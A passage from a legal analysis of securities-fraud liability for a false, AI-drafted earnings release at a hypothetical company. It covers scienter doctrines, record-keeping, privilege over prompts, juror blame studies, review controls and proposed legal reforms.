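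Mendoza treated Funko as one of the rare cases. Its business depended on selling figures before fashions changed, and an earlier $16.8 million write-down of unsold stock had cut the share price by 40% in a day. The two executives also attended regular meetings about the new software with the chief operating officer, who was spending one or two weeks a month at the warehouse. Mendoza thought the chief operating officer had very likely told them what he saw there.

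Business groups asked the court to rehear the case. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argues that Congress required particular facts, while the doctrine lets a judge guess what executives knew and then infer fraud from the guess. It adds that nobody has defined which operations are "core", and that companies often move warehouses or change software. It cites decisions from the First, Third, Fourth, Fifth and Tenth Circuits that give the doctrine only a supporting role. WLF's *Construction Laborers Pension Trust of Greater St. Louis v. Funko, Inc* (2026) mainly challenges a different part of the decision, which treated warnings about future risks as misleading because the problems had already occurred. The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case on 2 September.

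The Chamber's objection to the doctrine is good, because executives do sometimes miss important facts. It is less convincing about Funko, whose investors had alleged specific meetings and visits. But the meetings were about software, and no witness said that anyone at them had described the state of the warehouse.

The doctrine could greatly help Northvale's investor. Mendoza relied on *Berson v. Applied Signal* (2008), in which the Ninth Circuit found it hard to believe that executives had not known about stop-work orders that halted tens of millions of dollars of work, including work for one of the company's most important customers. Losing a customer worth 14% of revenue is similar. Northvale would answer that the notice was only nine days old, whereas Funko's trouble had lasted for months.

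If the judge sided with the investor, the case could go forward even in version A, in which no executive knew. Northvale would then have to produce the records that clear it, or settle. AI drafting barely weakens the investor's argument, which depends on what executives learn about the business, not on how the company writes its releases.

### Who benefits from a full log

In version A, a full log is Northvale's best evidence because it shows that nobody saw the notice or ignored a warning. In version C, the log could show that the finance chief checked the sentence against the customer's record and found that they matched, which would be strong evidence of good faith.

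The same log can help one person and hurt another. In version D, it clears the finance chief, Northvale's most senior defendant, who never received the warning, but it also shows the manager deleting that warning. A court would probably impute the manager's scienter to Northvale, so the log may leave the company worse off. Without the log, the manager could say that he remembered no warning, and there might be no way to prove otherwise.

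A log also shows how long reviews usually take. If the finance chief approved each of the last eight releases within two minutes of receiving it, a 20-minute review this quarter will look unusual.

A company has to decide whether to keep logs before it knows which kind of case it will face. A company that expects its reviewers to do their job has more to gain from keeping logs. In a memo on 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche gave companies another reason to keep them. He told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI system did and of the instructions, decisions and warnings around its use, according to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*. The memo creates no new legal duty, and private investors cannot enforce it.

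### Keeping the records

A company must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. For Northvale, that was probably no later than the day its shares fell 18%. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, anyone who knows of the allegations must also keep relevant documents, including electronic ones, while discovery is on hold, as if the other side had already asked for them.

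Much of the evidence may be gone by then. Suppose the drafting system deletes prompts after 30 days and the truth comes out ten weeks after the release. Northvale has probably broken no rule, because nobody had a reason to keep the prompts before they were deleted. Even when a company loses electronic records it should have kept, a federal judge can tell jurors to presume the records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

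Some companies also buy AI services with zero data retention, under which the supplier does not store prompts and outputs. Robinson reports that the Justice Department, in its memo, asks prosecutors to consider whether companies can justify this. Companies have good reasons for it, since an unpublished earnings release is inside information. But Northvale could keep its own copy of the prompts without losing that protection, so it would be hard to justify having no record anywhere.

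Other AI tools create records that nobody planned to keep. Sidley's *When the Meeting Minutes and the AI Transcript Don't Match* (2026) describes a case, decided by the Delaware Court of Chancery in August 2026, in which AI transcripts of board meetings differed from the official minutes. If a transcript of a Northvale sales meeting recorded someone telling the finance chief that the customer was leaving, version A would become a fraud case.

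### Whether prompts are privileged

Northvale might try to withhold its prompts under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, or under the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) rejected claims of attorney-client privilege and work-product protection by an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, Bradley Heppner used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence and later gave them to his lawyers. Agents found about 31 such documents at his home. Rakoff held that they weren't privileged because Claude is not a lawyer, its privacy policy allowed Anthropic to disclose users' conversations, and Heppner had not used it to get legal advice. They were not work product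 because his lawyers had not asked for them. Rakoff added that Claude might have counted as the lawyers' agent if the lawyers had asked Heppner to use it.

On the day Rakoff issued his written opinion, a Michigan magistrate judge held in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that work product did protect a litigant's ChatGPT drafts, The National Law Review reports. The cases differ partly because Warner was representing herself.

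Neither case involved a company using AI under a business contract. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* notes that business AI services offer much stronger confidentiality, but argues that conversations between non-lawyers and a model would still fail Rakoff's other tests.

Northvale's claim over its drafting prompts is weaker than Heppner's. The investor relations manager wanted an earnings release, not legal advice, and nobody was preparing for a lawsuit. Comments by Northvale's lawyers on a draft could be privileged, as could prompts the lawyers wrote while investigating after the share price fell. In 2024 a California judge protected prompts that lawyers had written for ChatGPT while preparing to sue OpenAI.

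Expert witnesses have less protection. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports a ruling that the basis for an expert's opinions included the prompts her team used to choose which documents she would read. Nobody had kept a complete record of those prompts. An expert who uses a model to search Northvale's logs should therefore save every prompt.

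### Asking the model afterwards

In *Heppner*, the government asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, and Judge Rakoff cited its reply that it was not a lawyer. Citing this was reasonable because the reply was a standing disclaimer, which the model is likely to repeat to anyone.

Asking a model why it wrote a particular sentence is much less useful. A new conversation normally contains nothing from the old one, so the model would only be proposing an explanation for text it had just been shown. The supplier may also have changed or withdrawn the model by the time of trial.

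A better method is to repeat the drafting. If Northvale kept the prompt, the retrieved files and the name of the exact model, an expert could run the request 100 times with the instruction to make the quarter sound solid and 100 times without it. If the false sentence appeared in 60 drafts with the instruction and five without it, that would be good evidence that the instruction caused the error. It would show the manager's intent only if he had seen similar results before.

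### How jurors assign fault to an AI system

When lawyers negotiate a settlement, both sides consider what a jury might do. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 people in the United States online to act as jurors in two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data.

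Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company running the AI system, the system's user and the system itself. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the system some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again.

One participant assigned 10% of the blame to the victim of the leaked manuscript, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI excluded, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell even though the AI's 15% had to be reassigned. Nguyen and colleagues call this shift of blame to the victim and user blame leakage. If a company should answer for all of its system's fault, some blame leaked to the victim or user in 73%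 of the answers that had blamed the AI. If everyone's share should instead grow in proportion, the figure is 27%.

Participants also learned rules under which a small change in percentages could decide whether the victim was paid. They rarely changed their answers enough to affect payment. Those who did tended to give new reasons based on the facts and not to mention the money.

All four cases concerned unintentional harm, and participants read short descriptions without hearing lawyers or discussing the case. The study therefore can't show how jurors would decide whether somebody meant to deceive investors. A juror who blames the model might conclude that no person meant to deceive them, and a jury with an instruction like the one in the Exxon trial would have to find that a single official had scienter.

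The results matter more once a jury has found recklessness. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, jurors assign a percentage of responsibility to everyone who contributed to the loss, and a defendant who did not knowingly break the law generally pays only its own share. Jurors who blame the model might then assign some of that blame to its supplier, from whom the investor probably cannot recover. If jurors instead shifted blame between Northvale and its employees, the investor would lose little, because Northvale is usually liable for its employees' conduct.

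## Drafting and approval procedures that catch errors

Most of the arguments over Northvale's release would not arise if someone had caught the false sentence before publication. Listed companies must already keep disclosure controls, but the SEC's rule does not explain how to check a draft that a model wrote. Two published guides partly cover this.

One set of guidance comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five accounting and auditing associations. Most listed US companies use COSO's general framework to assess their financial controls. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, 2026), written for COSO, applies that framework to AI. KPMG (2026) distinguishes guidance of this type from COSO's authoritative frameworks, so a company can reasonably take a different approach.

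The other is the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), a list of questions that prosecutors ask about a company's efforts to prevent wrongdoing. Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar (2026), in *AI and Corporate Compliance*, note that it was still in effect in March 2026, including the questions about AI that the department added in 2024.

Neither guide covers earnings releases in any detail. Suppose Northvale's controller has to turn the guides into a procedure for the next earnings release. The procedure should cover scripts as well as the release. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) describes a hypothetical company whose staff use AI to draft the chief executive's answers for an earnings call. Nobody checks the answers thoroughly, and one misdescribes the company's compliance with SEC disclosure requirements.

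### Choose which data the system may use

The controller first lists the sources the drafting system may take facts from and sets a maximum age for each. Revenue figures might come only from the closed accounts, and customer notices only from a database that staff updated that day. The system may reuse the layout of last quarter's release but not its facts, which removes one likely origin of Northvale's false sentence.

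Age limits on source data matter because a model rarely detects that a source has stopped updating. Emett describes a marketing team whose system summarised competitors' product launches. One data feed stopped updating, and the system kept producing summaries that left out a major competitor's new product. The team then added extra feeds, human review and automatic checks on the age of the data.

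Somebody has to maintain the list. A short list may exclude the record that contradicts the draft, while a long one may let secrets into the draft. In another of Emett's examples, an assistant that drafted quarterly shareholder letters included unpublished internal forecasts. The company then blocked unpublished figures from drafts unless its investor relations team had validated them. Northvale should probably do the same and restrict what the system may write more tightly than what it may read, because the system cannot flag a conflict with a notice it cannot open.

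The list is failing if drafts contain facts that nobody can find in any listed source, or if a busy source has had no new entries for weeks. Poor scans and supplier updates can also cause errors. Emett describes software that picked out termination clauses accurately from clean contract files but much less accurately from scanned faxes. A customer's notice could easily arrive as a scan. A supplier's update later made the software worse, but the company was monitoring accuracy and went back to the old version within 24 hours.

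### Split the draft into claims and trace each one to a source

Emett recommends treating a model's output as claims that need evidence. Northvale's sentence about its large customers contains up to ten claims. The first is that the list of customers above 10% of revenue (nine at most) is complete. The accounts can support that. The others are that each customer on the list had given no notice by the day of publication. No document can prove that a customer has not written, so for these the reviewer has to record which contract files and inboxes somebody searched, and when.

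A model can quickly split a draft into claims and suggest sources, but a person needs ten hours to check 300 claims at two minutes each. The controller has to choose which claims a person will check from scratch and which will only be sampled. A person should check from scratch any claim that could move the share price, however routine it sounds.

If the model supplies both a sentence and the passage that supports it, a reviewer who compares the two is still relying on the model. Emett draws a similar line for accounting controls. Management relies on AI if it approves a match between an entry and its documents after looking only at the AI's output, but not if a person redoes the matching. For the most important claims, the reviewer should find the source record without the model's help.

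This step has become a formality if the sources are old releases or do not support the sentence.

Tracing claims cannot reveal what a draft leaves out. Emett describes an AI process that recorded expenses based on past invoice patterns. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process failed to record the month's expense. Staff found the gap only by comparing the month's totals with what they expected. The controller needs a similar check for text, such as a standing list of events that every release must address, with the loss of a large customer near the top.

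### Ask the people most likely to know otherwise

In version B, one question to the account manager would have exposed the error. The controller should ask it before she sees the draft, because people tend to accept a finished sentence. She should ask "Has this customer told anyone that it may leave?" rather than "Is this paragraph correct?" Each account manager should answer in writing, and only about their own customer, so that inside information does not spread.

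Whom the controller asks matters as much as the question. In version C, the sales vice president would probably have repeated the lie, so the controller should ask someone who deals directly with the customer as well as the person responsible for the records.

With nine customers at most, asking takes a few hours each quarter, plus the wait for replies. The check may not be working if one-word replies all arrive within minutes, if staff count silence as a "no", or if the controller hears about a lost customer from someone nobody asked.

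### Record every warning and how somebody resolved it

The investor relations manager in version D could drop the warning because the draft passed through him on its way to the finance chief. A better system sends warnings straight to the approver and locks the draft until a named person has written down what they did about each one. Emett also recommends recording reviewers' disagreements, which helps the approver see that a sentence was contested.

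The controller has to decide which warnings can block publication. If all of them can, staff will face dozens every quarter and start dismissing them unread. Emett lists this "alert fatigue" among the risks of monitoring systems and suggests giving any rule that suppresses alerts an expiry date. A sensible compromise is to block publication only for warnings about claims that could move the share price, and to let reviewers clear the rest in groups.

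Explanations that all use the same words, or that people enter seconds after the warning appears, suggest that nobody is investigating. A lack of warnings can also be a bad sign, because models sometimes do not report files they could not open. The software around the model should therefore keep its own list of the files it failed to read.

### Name the approver and keep the record

Emett advises companies to separate control of an AI system's settings from approval of its output. At Northvale, the investor relations manager could keep running the system, but somebody else would check the claims. Each group of claims needs a named checker who knows the subject, and the whole release needs one named approver. Naming one person makes it harder for committee members to assume that somebody else has looked. The drawback is that a sensible approver will ask for more than 20 minutes for the review.

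Prosecutors ask whether a company has trained the people with approval authority, and whether those people know "when and how to escalate concerns". If an approver has never changed or rejected a draft, the controller should find out whether the drafts were excellent or the approver missed errors. One way is to plant false claims in a practice draft and count how many the approver finds.

Emett suggests keeping prompts, outputs, standing instructions, the model version and its settings where the stakes are high, but warns against documenting so much that the tool no longer saves work. Northvale should keep these records for at least five years, the longest that investors have to bring a fraud suit. Storage is cheap, but the records contain inside information, so the company must control who can open them. Once a year, the controller can test the records by picking a published sentence at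 random and tracing it back to its source and its checker.

### How much a second reviewer helps

Suppose a draft quarterly report contains 300 claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. On average, the draft has 6 errors. If a reviewer catches 60% of them, a given claim has a 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8% chance of being wrong and getting past the reviewer. On average, 2.4 errors remain, and the chance of publishing at least one is 1 − 0.992³⁰⁰, or about 91%.

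| Review | Errors left, on average | Chance of publishing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who catches 60% | 2.4 | 91% |
| A second, independent reviewer who catches 60% of what is left | 0.96 | 62% |
| A second reviewer who defers to the first and catches 20% of what is left | 1.92 | 85% |

The deferential reviewer costs as much as the independent one but removes a third as many errors. Even after two independent reviews, the published statement is more likely than not to contain an error. Most errors are trivial, though. If one in 20 would matter to investors, the chance that the statement contains one that matters is about 5%.

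Improving the draft helps more than adding reviewers. If better data and an early check of each claim cut the draft's error rate from 2% to 0.2%, a single reviewer would miss 0.24 errors on average, and the chance of publishing at least one would be 21%.

In practice, errors tend to cluster, because one outdated record can cause several of them. Clustering doesn't change the average number of errors per report, but it means that more reports have none and a few have many. If the company has linked each claim to its source, a reviewer who finds one of these errors can quickly find the others.

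Two reviewers are rarely independent. The errors the first one misses tend to be difficult, so even a conscientious second reviewer will probably catch fewer than 60% of them. To make the second review more independent, the controller can withhold the first reviewer's notes and have the second reviewer start from the company's records and work towards the draft. Emett also suggests comparing the output of independent AI models. This can expose a claim that one model invented, but not an error in a record that both models read.

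### The incentive not to ask

Every question adds to what someone at Northvale knows, and an investor claiming fraud has to prove knowledge. Suppose an account manager replies that the largest customer is "unhappy and looking around", and the controller decides that this is not a notice and leaves the sentence in. If the notice had arrived, the investor's lawyers would quote that reply as evidence that Northvale knew. If nobody had asked, the facts would look like version A, in which a fraud claim almost certainly fails. A cynical lawyer might therefore advise Northvale to ask fewer questions.

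Courts have left some room for this because they generally refuse to combine the innocent knowledge of separate employees. Besides the SAIC decision, Nyquist and colleagues cite *Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River*, a 2003 case about a federal nuclear site contractor. The Fourth Circuit rejected a jury instruction in that case that would have allowed this kind of "cobbling together".

A company that separates information on purpose risks a finding of wilful blindness. Nyquist and colleagues expect that prosecutors might also argue that a company's own policies show its guilty state of mind, without relying on any employee's.

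It is hard to prove that a company restricted access to avoid knowing something, because it can usually give a legitimate reason for the restriction. A company that never sets up a process for asking questions, and gives no reason, is even harder to accuse. The law therefore only partly removes the incentive not to know.

A company that asks the account manager whether a drafted statement is accurate, and acts on the answer, usually publishes a true statement, which leaves nothing to sue over. Asking strengthens a fraud case mainly against a company that hears bad news and publishes anyway. In doubtful cases, the controller's best protection is to call the customer after the account manager replies and record the result.

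Ignorance also doesn't help against claims that need no intent, and it can strengthen the SEC's case over disclosure controls.

Directors have their own reason to want answers, because under Delaware's *Caremark* decision (1996) they can be personally liable for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, such as never trying to set up a reasonable system for informing the board. Such a failure is very hard to prove, but Akin thinks companies are adopting AI so fast that even well-governed ones may lack such a system for AI. Damages in these cases normally go to the company, so the investor who lost $9,000 would gain little from a successful suit.

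### What good procedures protect against

Good procedures help a company most when it deals with prosecutors. The Department of Justice lets its prosecutors credit a compliance programme that concentrates on high-risk matters, even if the programme failed to prevent an offence. That credit can affect whether the department brings charges, how large a fine it seeks and whether it imposes an outside monitor.

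The memo of 3 December 2026, which includes questions about AI records, also covers compliance programmes more broadly. The Department of Justice (2026) announced it as guidance on companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", its term for advanced AI. A co-chair of its task force on the subject urged companies to define what AI agents may do, monitor their effects in real time and welcome independent testing. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reports that under the nine-page memo unplanned AI behaviour does not by itself create criminal liability. Prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness, and the memo strongly supports programmes that find problems early enough for the company to fix and report them.

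Paper safeguards count for less under the memo. Technical permissions and instructions to "follow the law" do not "by themselves establish effectiveness". So a line in Northvale's prompt telling the model to be accurate would count for little, while a log of account managers' answers could count for a good deal. The memo does not require a particular record-keeping method, and prosecutors keep their discretion.

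In an investor's fraud suit, good procedures are strong evidence that the approver was not reckless, though they are not a formal defence. They would help the finance chief in all four versions, but Northvale much less in version D, because a court could still impute the manager's state of mind to the company however good its rules were. A system that sent the warning directly to the finance chief would have protected Northvale better than any policy against deleting warnings.

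## Proposals for cases in which nobody intended to deceive

Good procedures make false statements rarer, but companies will still publish some. In versions A and B, an American investor who bought on the exchange and lost $9,000 has no private claim that is likely to succeed. This gap in the law arises when a company publishes a false statement outside an offering document, everyone connected with it was at most careless, and investors lose money when the truth comes out. Version D falls outside the gap because the investor relations manager had scienter. Whether version C falls inside it depends on which appeals court hears the case.

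### Reasons to leave the law alone

Fraud law has long excused honest error. If an analyst had misread a spreadsheet and written Northvale's sentence, the investor's claim would also have failed. Erickson cites Posner's economic argument, from an article on criminal law, that if courts punish accidents as they punish deliberate wrongs, people will also avoid lawful activities that carry some risk of accident. A listed company would then tell investors less.

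Shareholders also pay for the damages. Suppose people bought 5 million of Northvale's 50 million shares while the false sentence held up the price, and Northvale repaid their full loss of $9 a share. The bill would be $45 million, or 90 cents for every share. A buyer who still held 1,000 shares would receive $9,000 and indirectly pay $900 of it. A large fund is sometimes the buyer and sometimes the shareholder who pays, so over the years it mostly compensates itself, minus the lawyers' fees. In practice, the median settlement has not exceeded 2.5% of investors' losses in any year since 2014, according to figures that Erickson cites. She reports that most scholars therefore justify these suits as a deterrent, not as compensation.

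The argument that shareholders end up paying the damages is weaker than it seems, because they also pay when an executive lies, and investors can still sue in that case. But it is a good reason to judge any new claim mainly by how it would change companies' behaviour.

The SEC can already act without proving intent, so the gap concerns only private claims. But the SEC now brings far fewer cases, and First American's penalty shows how small fines for this kind of failure can be.

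### What AI drafting changes

Erickson points out that if only the speaker's state of mind counted, a company could avoid liability by making its statements through "walled-off representatives" who knew nothing about the business. This used to be impractical, because the representative had to ask somebody before saying anything detailed. A drafting system removes that obstacle. Northvale published a specific, confident sentence about its largest customers without involving anyone who dealt with them. It was probably only trying to save time, not to keep its finance chief ignorant.

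The company also decides how many people review the drafts and which records the system reads, and one system can write every release, script and chatbot answer. In a model that Erickson cites, the economist Steven Shavell showed that liability based on what people actually know gives a company a reason not to find out. AI drafting makes it much easier to act on this old incentive.

A drafting system may make fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces. Investors would then lose less overall, even if nobody were liable for the remaining errors. A rule that made AI drafting legally riskier for companies than human drafting could therefore leave investors worse off. But a company that stops checking its drafts keeps the savings, while the people who buy its shares bear most of the losses from errors.

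### Structural scienter

Erickson would let courts infer a company's scienter from how it is organised. She takes the idea from the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, which can reduce a convicted company's fine by up to 95% if it had effective compliance measures. A judge in a securities case would consider what employees had to report, whether they could raise suspicions, who supervised them, and what the company did once it discovered a fraud. Sufficiently bad arrangements could support a strong inference that the company meant to deceive. If an employee evaded sound arrangements, that would count against imputing the employee's scienter to the company. A company could also defend an odd structure by giving a legitimate business reason for it.

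Erickson tests the idea on a variation of Posner's General Motors example. In her version, the salespeople secretly agree to stop selling cars, a lie or an error produces a report of a million sales, and managers announce the figure in good faith, so none of them has scienter. She argues that so large a failure could happen only if somebody had designed the company to keep bad news from the top, or had designed it with extreme recklessness.

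Version A is a smaller case of the same kind. The investor would have a fair argument if Northvale's only way of finding out about lost customers was to let the drafting system read the database, but a weak one if Northvale had a sensible check that failed once. In version B, the argument would depend on whether Northvale required account managers to report departing customers to anyone who prepared its disclosures.

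Erickson's approach has a less welcome effect on version D. Today nearly every appeals court would probably impute the manager's scienter to Northvale. Under Erickson's approach, the company could reply that he had broken a good rule against deleting warnings, and the investor with the best claim might then have a weaker case.

Critics can object that bad organisation usually comes from neglect, and neglect is not intent. Abril and Olazábal, whose article was the source of the Sixth Circuit's *Omnicare* rule, also suggested finding scienter in "the corporation itself", but the court rejected that part as "highly theoretical". Erickson answers that senior people choose a company's structure deliberately, and that Congress required investors to plead the defendant's state of mind but did not define how a company comes to have one. Her answer is persuasive when somebody removed a check knowing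 what it was for, but if nobody at Northvale ever thought about checks, the inference that the company wanted to deceive people is weak. Bant's theory of systems intentionality faces the same difficulty in Australia.

Investors would also have to describe Northvale's internal arrangements before they could see its documents. Still, courts could adopt structural scienter on their own, while most of the alternatives would require Congress to act.

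### Objective standards for the use of AI

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry that rules based on intention might shield people from liability when they use programs that have no intentions. They suggest presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law requires recklessness or knowledge, they would instead require the people who design, maintain and use the program to act reasonably. Contract law already takes a similar approach, judging a party's intent by what a reasonable person would have understood. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) list factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person.

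Under the reasonableness standard, Northvale would probably be liable in version A because nine look-ups would have exposed the error. In version C, it would have a good defence if it was reasonable to trust the vice president's records.

Ayres and Balkin justify the change by arguing that the law requires proof of a defendant's actual state of mind in order to protect human liberty, and especially to keep people from being frightened out of saying valuable things. They point out that a program has no liberty and feels no fear. But the lawsuit would be against Northvale, whose executives can be frightened into saying less.

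They also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI. That principle calls for equal treatment, but their standard would be stricter for AI, since an investor misled by an honest analyst has to prove scienter. Two companies could publish the same false sentence and face different liability depending on whether a person or an AI drafted it, which would give companies a reason to hide their use of AI.

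One could argue that AI drafts need more checking because reviewers miss their errors. Ayres and Balkin make a similar argument about defamation. They would apply the ordinary rules to a person who publishes a model's output, but add a duty to take reasonable steps to verify it. They wrote in 2024 that users could not yet reasonably rely on the models without checking their output, and expected this might change. A reasonableness standard would adjust as models improved.

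Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced a similar bill for securities law, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, in December 2023. As Ayres and Balkin describe it, the bill would have replaced scienter with strict liability for securities violations unless the defendant "took reasonable steps to prevent" them. Northvale would have struggled to show such steps in version A. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

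### A duty on the company itself

Petrin argues that a company should owe a duty to use AI safely, whether or not any particular employee made a mistake, and that courts should judge managers mainly on whether they set up suitable systems and controls.

Neither the account manager's ignorance of the release nor the vice president's rank would matter much under such a duty, because a court would ask whether Northvale as a whole had met an objective standard. In version D, software that let one employee remove warnings would be evidence against the company, whatever his motive.

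Petrin rejects general strict liability for AI because the risks vary so much between uses, though he accepts that it may suit some narrow applications. He thinks a true gap in liability exists only when victims cannot rely on a negligence claim. Northvale's investors are in that position, since courts rarely recognise a duty of care to everyone who might buy a company's shares. His proposal would help them only if the new duty extended to the whole market, which he does not argue for.

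Warnings would create another problem. Petrin notes that courts give weight to them when AI output is wrong. In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after Mark Walters sued over an embezzlement accusation that ChatGPT had invented about him. If a warning could satisfy the new duty, companies would soon end their earnings releases with a line saying that AI helped write the text and may be wrong. The duty would need to specify that a warning is not enough, at least for facts the company can easily check.

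### A negligence claim with capped damages

Congress could address the problem more directly by letting investors who buy on an exchange sue over careless false statements, while limiting the company's liability. Courts would then not have to pretend that Northvale intended anything.

Ontario has allowed a similar claim since the end of 2005. Investors who buy on the exchange do not have to show that they relied on the statement. If the error is in one of a company's main filings, such as its financial statements, the company has to prove that it made a reasonable investigation. The law normally caps the company's damages at 5% of its market value or C$1 million, whichever is greater. But for other documents, including most press releases, investors must prove that the company knew the truth, deliberately avoided learning it or was guilty of gross misconduct. Ontario's law would therefore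 probably not help the reader of Northvale's release in version A, although it could if the same sentence appeared in the quarterly filing.

An American version could cover releases and use a lower cap. With 50 million shares at $50, Northvale was worth $2.5 billion, so a 1% cap would be $25 million. If buyers had lost $45 million, each would recover five-ninths of their loss. The investor who lost $9,000 would receive $5,000.

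Business groups would object that every sharp fall in a share price would bring a lawsuit. The scienter requirement lets judges dismiss weak cases early, but whether a company was careless usually depends on what happened inside it, so more cases would survive and companies would settle them to avoid the cost of discovery. The cap reduces the pressure to settle but doesn't remove it. Ontario also requires a judge's permission before such a case can proceed, and the investor must have a reasonable chance of winning to get it. Congress could add a defence for companies that can show a record of checking the particular statement, which would give Northvale a strong reason to keep such records.

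### A certificate from a named officer

Congress or the SEC could extend executive certification to earnings releases by requiring a named officer to certify with each release that someone has checked its important factual claims against their sources.

This would leave fewer people innocently ignorant. In version A, Northvale's finance chief would either have arranged the check, and probably found the notice, or have signed a certificate knowing that nobody had checked. In the second case, signing would be a deliberate lie about the check, which is much easier to prove than recklessness about the customer. Investors would still have to connect the false certificate to their losses, and might have to argue that it also showed recklessness about the sentence.

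The certificate would help little in version C, where somebody could honestly check the sentence against the false record. It would help in version B only if it also certified that somebody had asked the account managers.

Requiring an officer to certify that a statement was checked would probably lead to box-ticking at many companies, with junior staff signing certificates to protect the officer who signs last. Planned spot checks by the company's auditor would help. The requirement should apply whether a person or a model wrote the draft, because a rule limited to AI-drafted text would be hard to enforce when a model has written or edited nearly every sentence.

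### Treating unchecked AI drafts as reckless

The SEC or Congress could instead declare it reckless to publish an AI-drafted statement of material fact that no person has checked against a source. Investors could then use the existing fraud claim without having to argue about how obvious the danger was.

The rule's effect would depend largely on what counts as a check. Northvale's finance chief spent 20 minutes reading the release. If that were enough, the rule would change nothing in versions A and B. If a check required comparing the release with its source, the finance chief would be reckless in both versions, as would many people who read a draft closely and believed it.

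The SEC probably lacks the power to make a rule for private suits that treats careless approvers as reckless. *Hochfelder* prevents it from extending Rule 10b-5 beyond the statute, which requires a culpable state of mind, and a careless approver does not have one just because a rule says so. Congress could make the rule, but it would be creating a negligence claim labeled as recklessness, with no cap on damages. The rule would also become less suitable as models make fewer mistakes and a sensible company no longer needs to check every claim. A rebuttable presumption would adapt better, since a company could answer it with evidence that it had tested the system on statements of the same kind.

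The table shows how each proposal would probably affect Northvale's liability to exchange buyers if a legislature or court adopted it. The table covers only the new route, so the existing fraud claim would remain available in version D.

| Proposal | A: nobody involved knew | B: account manager knew | C: vice president falsified data | D: manager removed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural scienter | Only if Northvale had no real check | Only if account managers had no duty to report | Probably not, if he evaded sound controls | Depends on whether the system made removal easy |
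| Objective standards | Probably liable | Probably liable | Not if trusting the records was reasonable | Liable |
| Company's own duty | Liable only if the duty covers investors | Liable only if the duty covers investors | Doubtful | Liable only if the duty covers investors |
| Capped negligence claim | Probably liable, up to the cap | Probably liable, up to the cap | Not if the checks were reasonable | Liable, up to the cap |
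| Officer's certificate | Possible, if nobody made the certified check | Possible, if it covers asking account managers | Unlikely | Possible, if it covers warnings |
| Recklessness by rule | Liable if reading alone is not a check | Liable if reading alone is not a check | Unlikely | Liable if nobody checked the source |

### Bills before legislatures

Current AI bills mostly concern the companies that build models, and Northvale only uses one.

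The most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force.

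The draft is unlikely to help the investor in version A. Northvale did not develop the model, so the only possible defendant is the model's supplier. The model also took no action against the investor. It gave text to Northvale, which published it. An investor misled directly by a chatbot would have a better argument, but would still need a court to treat a loss on shares as the kind of harm the law covers.

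The other two bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, mainly concern the testing and approval of advanced models. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, has also proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a duty of care for AI firms. Neither proposal would change Northvale's position much.

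The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, covers deployers as well as developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary defines a deployer as anyone who "uses or operates a covered product" for personal or commercial purposes, which clearly includes Northvale. But the bill adapts product liability, with claims for defective design and failure to warn, and its headings refer to harm "to business or consumer". An investor who never used the product fits neither word well. The bill might do more for Northvale, as a business harmed by a defective tool, than for its shareholders.

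Campaigners want stricter rules for the largest developers. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier models. An 18% fall in one company's shares would not qualify. The bill would also bar defendants from arguing that a model acted "unexpectedly or contrary to its design". Like California's similar law, this provision would not supply the scienter that a federal fraud claim requires.

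In Europe, the proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in claims over harm from AI, but the European Commission withdrew it. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps with Jahangir (2026) in the interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Even under the directive, investors would have needed a national law that made companies liable for careless statements to the market.

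### Deterrence and the risk of saying less

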